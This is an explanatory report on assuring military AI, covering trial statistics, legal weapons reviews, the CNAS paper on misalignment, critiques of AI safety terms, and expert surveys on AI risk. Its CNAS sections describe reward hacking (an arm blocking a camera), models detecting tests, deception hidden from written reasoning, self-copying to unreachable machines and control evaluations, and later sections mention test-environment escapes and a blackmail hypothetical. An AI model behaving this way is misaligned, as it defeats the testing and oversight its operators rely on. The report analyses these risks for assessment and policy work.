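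Tests that start with the model may be of little use in predicting how well it will do a particular job. An officer can't infer from a model's skill at breaking into networks whether it can distinguish a truck from a missile launcher in fog. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the testers may just have failed to find the right prompt. Even with a reliable score, an official who has to accept a risk still doesn't know how often something will go wrong.

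### What lawyers and ethicists check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers. They also consider whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

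A legal review can catch problems that have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, an autonomous drone might be lawful against warships in the open sea but unlawful in a crowded port, even with the same software and error rate. However, the headquarters tool only recommends targets, so a government might decide that it isn't a weapon and doesn't need a review. Lawyers also depend on engineers to tell them how a system behaves, and the review's conclusion may no longer hold if the model changes.

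An impact assessment is broader. Before an agency adopts a system, assessors work out whom it would affect, how it might harm them and whether they could challenge its decisions. A border agency that wants to score visa applicants could consult migrants' groups, but an army can't realistically consult the residents of a town it may bomb, and it may keep the whole system secret.

Ethicists and lawyers also trace responsibility by establishing, for each decision, who had the information, authority and time to stop it. For the targeting tool, those responsible might include the company that trained the model, the official who accepted its risks, the analyst who passed on its recommendation and the commander who approved the strike. MIL-STD-882E helps because it requires the programme to record who accepted each risk, but it gives the family of a civilian killed in a strike no way to hold that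 person to account.

None of these methods estimates how often a system will fail. For that, assessors still need the engineers' tests.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose an officer will accept the targeting tool only if it mislabels fewer than 1 vehicle in 1,000. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, this chance is 0.999ⁿ. It falls to 5 per cent when

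*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

After about 3,000 trials without an error, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that a tool's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A tool with that rate or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in that many trials. If the tool makes one error, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed. A rate of one in a million requires about 3 million trials. Aviation's threshold of one in a billion would require 3 billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft engineers can't establish that rate by testing alone, so they also analyse the design and calculate how failures of its parts could combine.

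Even after 3,000 perfect trials, a tool that meets the target of 99.9 per cent accuracy could make nearly ten mistakes a day if it analyses 10,000 vehicles daily. Its error rate for one group could also be higher than its average. If only 150 of the 3,000 test images show aid convoys, a perfect record on those images is evidence only that the error rate for aid convoys is below about 2 per cent. An impact assessor would want to know that before anyone told an aid agency that the tool was 99.9 per cent accurate.

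The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the tool makes 1 error in 10,000 in clear weather but 1 in 20 in snow, it has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials in clear weather. The testers' calculation would be correct only for those conditions. If snow then falls on a tenth of the tool's working days, its overall error rate is about 5 in 1,000, five times the limit.

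A new version of the model raises the same problem, because the old trials tested a different system. If a supplier updated its model every month, testers would need about 100 new trials a day to keep their claim of 1 in 1,000. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), an Army webinar on aviation software, lists continuous software updates and faster adoption of AI among the changes safety staff have to deal with, and says detailed guidance is lacking.

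A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with below 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the newer model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. More trials of the same kind don't help. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

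### The coin at the right-hand edge

A system can pass a test for the wrong reason without recognising that it is being tested. CNAS describes an AI agent that researchers trained to get through obstacle courses and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right and reached the coin every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge.

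This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so training did not favour the first goal over the second. Testing the agent on another 3,000 levels with the coin on the right would not have revealed the problem, because it would have completed them all perfectly.

Reward hacking is a different problem, in which the reward itself is faulty. In another of CNAS's examples, a robotic arm was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators scored it through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Better scoring might have fixed this, whereas the coin agent needed more varied training.

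CNAS gives a military version of the coin problem, in which a system is trained for tactical success without regard for escalation. If every training exercise ended when one side won the battle, the goals of winning the battle and winning without starting a larger war might always have led to the same moves. The difference would appear only in a crisis where the goals conflicted.

### Misalignment in security work

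CNAS wants defence officials to treat misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable targeting system usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one that has learned to look for the wrong targets may only get better at finding them. An unreliable system also makes scattered mistakes, some of which it may later correct, while a misaligned one may keep working towards the wrong goal and even resist correction.

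The paper gives several reasons why this could be more likely in national security. War creates unfamiliar situations, and enemies try to make them worse. Developers mostly train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas an intelligence service needs a model that can withhold secrets, deceive an enemy and help direct force, but only with authorisation. CNAS also worries that the many stories in training data about military AI turning on its operators might influence models the military uses.

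The evidence for some of this is thin. In March 2026, before that summer's breakouts from test environments, CNAS acknowledged that there had been only limited research into whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely, and that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. Its argument is strongest where it depends least on speculation about a model's motives. The coin agent, for example, was not misbehaving deliberately, but the same flaw in a system controlling a weapon would be just as dangerous as deliberate misbehaviour.

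CNAS is most concerned about the use of AI in hacking and in AI development. A model with advanced hacking skills might copy itself to computers its operators can't reach, and one that helps develop other AI systems might pass its faults on to them, for example by generating their training data.

Its recommendations combine practices from different communities. It calls for government agencies to hire people who understand alignment and to test models in realistic copies of military systems, much as they already use practice networks for cyber operations. It also calls for *control evaluations*, in which a red team acts as a misaligned model. The team gets the access the model would have, perhaps to email or a code repository, and looks for ways to do damage without being caught. Finally, it suggests that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model's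 faults don't affect everything and each model can help check the other.

CNAS also warns that officials could make deception harder to detect by testing for the wrong thing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes an intention to deceive. If agencies reject any model that does this, developers may train their models to leave such intentions out of the reasoning without making the models less deceptive.

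Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the paper, which advises defence officials in terms they already use. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, commented on it. The Pentagon may not follow the advice, but Congress has created some opportunities to use it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and requires testing standards for models that intelligence agencies want to buy.

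### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Other critics think the Pentagon should learn less from AI safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of stripping safety engineering terms of their meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group known for criticising the AI industry, and Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer. They share many of the ethics community's concerns, but here they defend the military's testing standards.

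Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He believed that technical experts should calculate the risks and society should decide how much to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, comparable to the ordinary risks of living. Society has to choose such a limit before engineers can build a safety case to show that a particular system meets it.

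Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, described a target "set based on a safety case", which lets the people who have to pass the test help decide the pass mark. Other developers promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what would count as one or what probability they would accept. Engineers, by contrast, give protective equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system, a numerical safety integrity level. Level 3 equipment may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times that it is needed. Three thousand trials without a failure would barely be enough to place a system at the least strict end of that range.

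They make a similar complaint about the term "red-teaming". In cyber security, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, red-teaming often just means trying to get bad outputs from a model. They consider this closer to a stress test, and a poor one if nobody has specified where the model will be used. They also object to general benchmarks, because a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can select targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

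This dispute over vocabulary has practical consequences if, as they fear, an official approves a system because its paperwork includes something called a safety case. They also argue that developers use the supposed race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify deploying AI quickly, with lower standards than the military would otherwise demand.

The criticism of the terms is convincing, but the claim about lower standards is harder to prove. Khlaaf and Myers West show that AI companies have no agreed thresholds and that some military projects have tested models in a general way, but they give no example of a weapons programme that relaxed a numerical limit because of AI safety research. The older system is also less democratic than their account of Starr suggests, since under MIL-STD-882E an official decides what is acceptable.

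They are also too quick to treat alignment as speculative. A weapon that has learned the wrong goal can kill people, so it is a hazard under any definition of safety.

In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon was prepared to accept the risk of "imperfect alignment". CNAS points out that the strategy doesn't define alignment. An engineer following MIL-STD-882E would have had to write down who might die and how likely that was.

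### When there is no specification

The main reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that their methods assume a specification. With conventional software, an engineer can check the rules in the code against its written requirements. CNAS argues that neural networks break this assumption, because their behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A general-purpose model also has no fixed job, so nobody can write a complete list of correct outputs for a system that might both summarise intercepted calls and write code.

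Khlaaf and Myers West can answer that even if the model as a whole has no specification, each use can still have one. The headquarters can decide which vehicles its targeting tool must recognise, in what weather, and how many errors are acceptable. If it can't, it should not use the tool to select targets. The AI Now Institute goes further, saying that the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until developers can provide enough assurance.

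Both sides are partly right. Limiting the tool to one job makes it possible to set a pass mark, but engineers still can't read the model's logic, so they have to rely much more on trials, which have all the limitations described above. The pass mark also doesn't cover actions outside the job. For example, the requirements for an email assistant might include speed and accuracy, and a model could meet all of them for a year and then blackmail someone.

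Control evaluations partly avoid this problem, because it is much easier to specify what a barrier should do than what a general-purpose model should do. Engineers can write down that the targeting tool must never reach the internet or send an order to a weapon, and a red team can try to make it do either. This also fits MIL-STD-882E, which ranks removing a hazard by design above training people to watch for it. But a barrier can't make the tool's recommendations correct, and a red team may miss a way past the barrier that a more capable model would find.

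The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposed Pentagon reporting scheme that would count an AI system operating outside its approved guardrails as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. These reports would help to check whether barriers hold in practice.

Barriers also make a system less useful. CNAS expects pressure to loosen them as models improve, because an intelligence model is more useful with access to more data, and a hacking model is most effective on the open internet. If the barriers were loosened, a commander would notice the benefits immediately, but the testers would have to start their trials again.

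## Surveys of AI experts, engineers and security officials

Officials may share safety researchers' fears even if they work for a department that rewards speed. A confidential survey might reveal these fears, which won't appear in the department's strategy papers. But the surveys so far are small, and their organisers asked different kinds of people different questions.

### Would engineers work for the Pentagon?

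After Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, defence officials feared that the best AI engineers would refuse to help the military. This fear prompted the early surveys. In a survey published in 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals in the United States how they felt about Pentagon-funded work. Thirty-eight per cent felt positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative.

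Both supporters and opponents could cite these results, since about 77 per cent of the professionals weren't negative and about 63 per cent weren't positive. Even if CSET had drawn its 160 people at random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points. The survey shows little more than that supporters outnumbered opponents and a large group hadn't taken a side.

RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work, published a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers in 2022. They were most uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, which suggests that some engineers who would turn down a weapons project might accept one on logistics or cyber defence. Under 2 per cent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, against almost 20 per cent of those in the defence industry. An engineer at a technology company is therefore unlikely to work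 near anyone who can describe how a military headquarters uses software. But these figures can't show that military service changes opinions, because people who approve of the armed forces are more likely to enlist and later to join a defence company.

Engineers who do not object to military work may still dislike how a defence bureaucracy operates. RAND published a companion study of organisational culture.

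Both surveys date from the years after Maven, before armed forces began using general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to what engineers would say now.

### Three newer samples

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the survey of national security practitioners that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues analysed. IST invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions. Of these, 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them by interview instead of online. IST offered each of them $150. About 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author, said at the launch that her institute had previously found such people very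 difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The panel spanned more than one community. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, lists risk practitioners from financial services, experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and university researchers. A hundred panellists claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, a typical ethics subject, and 120 claimed expertise in dangerous AI capabilities, a typical safety subject.

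The third survey mostly covers people who build or study machine learning but don't specialise in its risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why some of them worry about a catastrophe and others don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of those who described their work were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. The responses date from 2024 or later, because one of the texts Field gave respondents to read is from 2024.

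All three samples lean towards people with an interest in the subject. Some 93 per cent of IST's respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample probably includes few officers who have to use AI targeting tools but have no involvement in AI governance. In Saeri and colleagues' panel, 269 members had at least two years' experience working on AI risk. Field found most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

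The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, supported IST's survey and was a partner in it. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and its report includes views that campaigners would dislike, such as those of respondents who dismiss talk of AGI as hype. Still, a funder can influence which questions researchers ask and who is willing to answer them.

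People interested in AI policy don't necessarily fear AI, and some are enthusiastic about it. Of IST's respondents, 78 per cent named cybersecurity and defence among the government functions that could benefit most from AI, and one complained that leaders had focused too much on the risks. The sample probably exaggerates how much the security community thinks about AI, but it is less clear whether it exaggerates how worried the community is.

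### What each group worries about most

The table shows the leading answers to each survey's most general question.

| | Security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Machine-learning researchers (Field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 111, all US-based | 272, from 37 countries | 111, mostly academics |
| Question | Top three AI threats to US national security | Top three of 24 risks over five years | Agreement with nine statements |
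| Highest | Adversarial misuse, 72% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 77% |
| Second | Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation, 51% | Power centralisation, 23.5% | Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about, 57% |
| Third | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% each | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% | Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, 51% |
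| Fourth | | Loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities, 21.6% each | Catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 43% |

The first two groups appear to have a lot in common. The experts' top risk covers AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, which were also IST's examples of adversarial misuse, and disinformation is near the top of both lists.

The percentages are much less comparable than the descriptions, so practitioners didn't necessarily care almost three times as much about weapons as the experts did. Saeri and colleagues asked panellists to pick their top three from 24 risks, so random choices would have put each risk in 12.5 per cent of top threes on average. They also listed overlapping concerns separately. If they had combined weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities, up to 48 per cent of panellists would have chosen the combined risk. Disinformation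 combined with the loss of a shared reality could have reached 44 per cent, close to the practitioners' 51 per cent.

The questions also differed in scope, since IST asked about threats to the United States, while Saeri and colleagues asked about harm in general. Their panel's second choice was power centralisation, in which wealth and power collect among those who own powerful AI. Even someone who worries about an American company becoming too powerful at home might not mention that risk when asked about national security.

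Field didn't ask anyone to rank risks, so the last column can't show priorities. No column represents humanitarian lawyers or disarmament campaigners, although some members of the Delphi panel work on related subjects.

Comparing professions within a single survey would avoid most of these problems, because everyone would have answered the same question. The supplements to the Delphi study describe the panel by type of employer but don't break down the results that way. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, but only 12 panellists said they worked for a government, so a percentage for that group would have a margin of error of up to 28 points. The category also doesn't separate defence ministries from AI safety institutes.

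The samples aren't completely independent either. The Delphi study's contributing authors include Tkeshelashvili and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of talk about an AI race. Many of the contributing authors also served on the study's panel.

General survey questions can obscure how much a risk matters in a particular job. The Delphi panel ranked overreliance on AI only twentieth of the 24 risks by severity, although it came eighth among top concerns. IST asked more specific questions about nuclear weapons. Of its 42 respondents, mostly defence specialists and experts on weapons of mass destruction, 62 per cent put automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks. A specialist thinking of an officer with a few minutes to judge a missile warning may take overreliance more seriously than someone assessing a list of risks that ranges from toxic content to environmental harm.

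### Losing control

Thirty-nine per cent of practitioners put "ceding agency" in their top three. This happens gradually, as staff hand over one decision after another until nobody remembers how to make them. One respondent worried about which "human skills atrophied" as a result. Kelly warned about this same decline in judgement.

IST also asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at at least 10 per cent. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent.

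Some of that spread may come from respondents interpreting the question differently. An AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend and one that nobody will ever be able to stop are both operating outside human control. A respondent thinking of the first could reasonably answer 90 per cent, and one thinking of the second 5 per cent, even if they agreed on how likely each was.

The ambiguity became more important when OpenAI and other developers disclosed the incidents of July 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their fieldwork coincided with the most serious AI incidents on record, but IST stopped collecting answers before those disclosures. The incidents arguably settle the question in its weaker sense. Respondents might give higher numbers today, or they might point out that the escapes were temporary.

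The 33 per cent is also a rough figure for other reasons. Nineteen respondents gave inconsistent forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI, for example by giving a later date for a 10 per cent chance than for a 50 per cent chance, which suggests that some found it hard to estimate probabilities. The 239 people who were invited but didn't complete the survey might also have answered differently. If all 111 respondents answered this question, about 97 of them put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent or more. In the extreme case where none of the other 239 would have done so, the share would fall from 87 per cent of respondents to 28 per cent of everyone invited.

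Most respondents distinguished a loss of control from a catastrophe. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent.

The Delphi panel's figures look more alarming. On average, experts saw a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and about a 17 per cent chance that misalignment would. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to about 12 and 9 per cent. But the panel could count a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, while IST asked only about deaths. A few very high estimates can also pull up an average. If nine experts say 5 per cent and one says 90, the average is 13.5 per cent. And Saeri and colleagues asked people to rate only the risks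 they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

Field's respondents disagreed most about whether people could simply switch off an AI that misbehaved. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The safety group probably had only seven members, since all nine of its averages are whole numbers divided by seven.

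IST asked 42 respondents, mostly cyber security experts, a related question about whether operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident and 28 per cent were somewhat confident. Another 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how the system was built, which is also what a safety engineer working to MIL-STD-882E would say. These security specialists seem to have more in common with the safety researchers than with the average machine learning academic.

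### The 61 per cent

Sixty-one per cent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable, a result IST described as striking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 with how much catastrophic risk the respondent thought society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI.

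Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher band than the one they would accept, 9 put it in the same band and 22 in a lower one. The 9 could include someone who expected a 2 per cent risk and would accept 4 per cent, since both numbers fall between 1 and 5. The 25 whose estimate clearly exceeded their limit are 45 per cent of those who answered both questions, which isn't a majority, and 23 per cent of all respondents.

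IST chief executive Philip Reiner and former Pentagon AI chief Shanahan leave these qualifications out of their foreword, which refers to "a majority of respondents".

About 24 per cent of respondents were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk. Some may not have known what level to name, while others may have objected to any trade of lives for strategic advantage. About 35 per cent of respondents would accept a risk of less than 1 per cent, and 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more.

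Speakers at the launch overstated other results. Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median estimate of the probability was 33 per cent. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins, said 70 per cent thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons. In the published results, 33 per cent of the roughly 25 people who answered that section thought so, and another 37 per cent expected it within two or three years.

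Hopkins found more agreement about the danger in this group than among the people she talks to who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. That could mean security specialists either see a threat the biologists overlook or underestimate how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen. Some of IST's own respondents made the second argument.

### Red lines

IST asked which limits respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

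| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
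| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The near-unanimous answer at the top is close to existing American policy, so it would require very little change from these respondents' institutions. Support is weakest for limits on autonomous killing and mass surveillance, the two that matter most to many people in AI ethics, though the sample is too small to distinguish either figure clearly from an even split. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was also about these two subjects.

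Respondents who didn't choose a limit weren't necessarily against it. Some may have thought that a ban on lethal autonomy would rule out defensive weapons such as a ship's close-in gun. Others may not have seen surveillance as a likely cause of escalation, which the question asked about. Even so, the order of the list fits the difference between the communities fairly well. Practitioners most often chose limits that would prevent a disaster for their own country, and less often chose those that mainly protect individuals from a state.

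Lethal uses also bothered the engineers RAND surveyed, so the groups may have similar doubts about autonomous killing. But RAND studied engineers' comfort with military uses, while IST asked about rules for governments, and an engineer can refuse to work on a weapon without wanting the army to give it up.

Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38 per cent of practitioners chose "balanced", 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Reiner and Shanahan describe this as tilted towards caution, but the difference amounts to about three people. The difference was clearer among those with strong preferences, with 12 per cent strongly prioritising safety and 2 per cent speed. Only 10 per cent would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

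About 61 per cent of practitioners said the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. Yet the practitioners rated international coordination the least effective of the ways to reduce catastrophic risk on IST's list. They rated testing and evaluation, which a country can do without anyone else's consent, the most effective.

### Would more reading change their minds?

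Field suggests that one reason for the disagreement is that sceptics haven't read the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never come across "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, such as staying switched on, help an AI achieve almost any goal, or had only heard the name. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew less about it.

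If Field is right, better explanations could bring the communities closer. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and taking catastrophic risks seriously was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

Field's own experiment counts against the explanation. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four passages, which included a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by Aschenbrenner and an ordinary magazine article for comparison. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of what a longer education might do, but the result gives little reason to expect that a good briefing paper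 would settle the matter.

Knowing the jargon is also a poor measure of knowing the idea behind it. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same claim. Knowing the term may mainly show that someone belongs to the AI safety community.

Some respondents who doubted the catastrophic scenarios were still worried about AI. In the open answers, one respondent said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another named slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more likely. Both concerns are familiar in AI ethics. Someone with these views might agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so be grouped on Field's scale with someone who thinks AI is harmless.

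### What officials say about their own institutions

IST's respondents mostly saw institutional gaps in America's defences against AI threats. They most often cited slow responses (59 per cent), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48 per cent) and coordination between government and industry (38 per cent).

In their open answers, respondents agreed that institutions were the problem but wanted to change them in different ways. Some blamed slow procurement and a culture that can't tolerate a failed programme, and wanted the military to adopt AI faster. Others said the government had no independent way to test what companies sell it. One described an administration under pressure to deregulate, in which safety would keep taking "a back seat".

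Reiner and Shanahan conclude that the security community has largely reached the right verdict on AI, but that this hasn't been enough to make its institutions act. IST's survey offers some support for this. Only 29 per cent of practitioners favoured speed over safety, a few months after the Secretary of War had written in a memorandum that moving too slowly was the greater risk. The survey and the memorandum didn't address exactly the same question, though, and the political appointees who write such memoranda may think quite differently from the practitioners IST surveyed.

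People who work in large organisations often blame the institution, but this is an opinion. Showing that a particular rule or incentive changed a decision would require other evidence.

IST promised respondents confidentiality, which their jobs don't offer, and some had already left government and no longer had a superior to please. The published results don't separate current from former officials. The same answers from both groups would suggest that official incentives affect what people do more than what they believe. If current officials were less worried than former ones, their jobs might have influenced their beliefs, or the worried ones might have left.

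## Separate literatures and separate rules

The officials in IST's survey thought their institutions were to blame for America's weak defences against AI. Published documents provide evidence that anyone can check, because they show what a conference, law or policy covers and what it leaves out.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller, who found that about half of established authors use terms from both safety and ethics, also studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, mostly on machine learning and language processing. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. They linked authors who had written any of these papers together, leaving out people with only one paper.

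Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same field. Random mixing between two groups of equal size would have produced about 50 per cent.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but they can't have labelled people that strictly. Co-authors share the keywords in their joint paper, so someone whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written one with someone whose papers contain only ethics terms. With strict labels, the figure would have been 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each author to the field whose terms that author used more.

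Shared keywords also raise the figure. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two papers, including one on reward hacking that they wrote together. That paper makes up half of each person's record, so they will probably get the same label even if their other papers have nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the authors' labels, but this doesn't remove the problem. They would have had to shuffle the papers' labels and then reassign the authors' labels from those.

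Their other results show a smaller gap. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, but this mostly reflects academic networks in general, where a few prolific authors connect everyone. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, compared with 52.9 per cent when the labels were random.

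*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a separate classification of 4,317 of the same papers. The two classifications agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers but only 27 per cent of the safety papers. Most of the other "safety" papers were about reliability or general machine learning. Much of the gap may therefore be between ethicists and engineers who wouldn't consider themselves part of the AI safety community. This depends on how safety is defined, though, because some reliability work, such as coping with unfamiliar inputs, has been on safety researchers' own list of problems since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

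None of the 12 conferences is about defence, so the study can't show how far military AI researchers are from either field. That distance would also be harder to measure, because many of those researchers write classified reports, which don't appear in public databases.

International reviews of AI safety also leave out most military uses. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government AI institutes and universities, contributed to the resulting document. None listed a defence ministry or armed force as an employer, though one, Neil Davison, used to advise the ICRC on autonomous weapons. The document covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but has no chapter on military use.

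The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight chapters on risks, and none is about how armed forces use AI. Both reviews cover general-purpose AI, which is a reasonable ground for leaving out weapons, since many run on narrower software. But it is a weaker reason for ignoring military use altogether, because armed forces are now adopting general-purpose models.

### Exemptions for defence

Civilian AI law has similar gaps. The European Union's AI Act (2024) doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, not the user, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army, but ends when the purpose changes. If a defence ministry lends a surveillance system to the police, the Act applies to what the police do with it.

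The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments also don't have to apply it when protecting their national security interests, although they must still respect human rights law. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and limited it to non-military subjects. The Assembly deals with military AI through its disarmament committee.

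The Council of Europe's 1949 statute already excluded national defence from its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Negotiators who wanted the same AI rules for hospitals and armies would have faced these legal obstacles, so the exclusions aren't good evidence that they thought military AI was safe.

### One model, two buyers

Suppose a European company sells a general-purpose model to a public hospital and the defence ministry in the same country. The hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the ministry builds it into a targeting tool like the one at the headquarters. The table assumes that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have taken effect.

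| Check | Hospital triage tool | Ministry targeting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests the model for large-scale risks | Required for the most powerful models | Probably required for the shared model, but not for a military-only version |
| Supplier shows that the finished system meets set standards | Required by the AI Act | Depends on the ministry's own rules |
| User assesses effects on people's rights | Required by the AI Act | Not required by the AI Act |
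| Lawyers review it as a weapon | No | Required if it counts as a weapon, or a means or method of warfare |
| User must distinguish civilians, act proportionately and take precautions | No | Required in every attack |
| People affected can ask for an explanation | Yes, for decisions that seriously affect them | Not under the AI Act |

The developer's tests are the main check that both buyers share. The military exemption covers AI systems, not the models inside them, so a company that sells its model to both the military and hospitals probably still has to run those tests. But if the company retrained the model on intercepted calls and sold that version only to the ministry, the Act might not require anyone to test it.

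The ministry may have to do less than the table suggests, because the government might decide to skip the legal review, as with the headquarters tool. Officers would still have to follow the law of war, but no international rule would specifically require anyone to test the tool before its first use.

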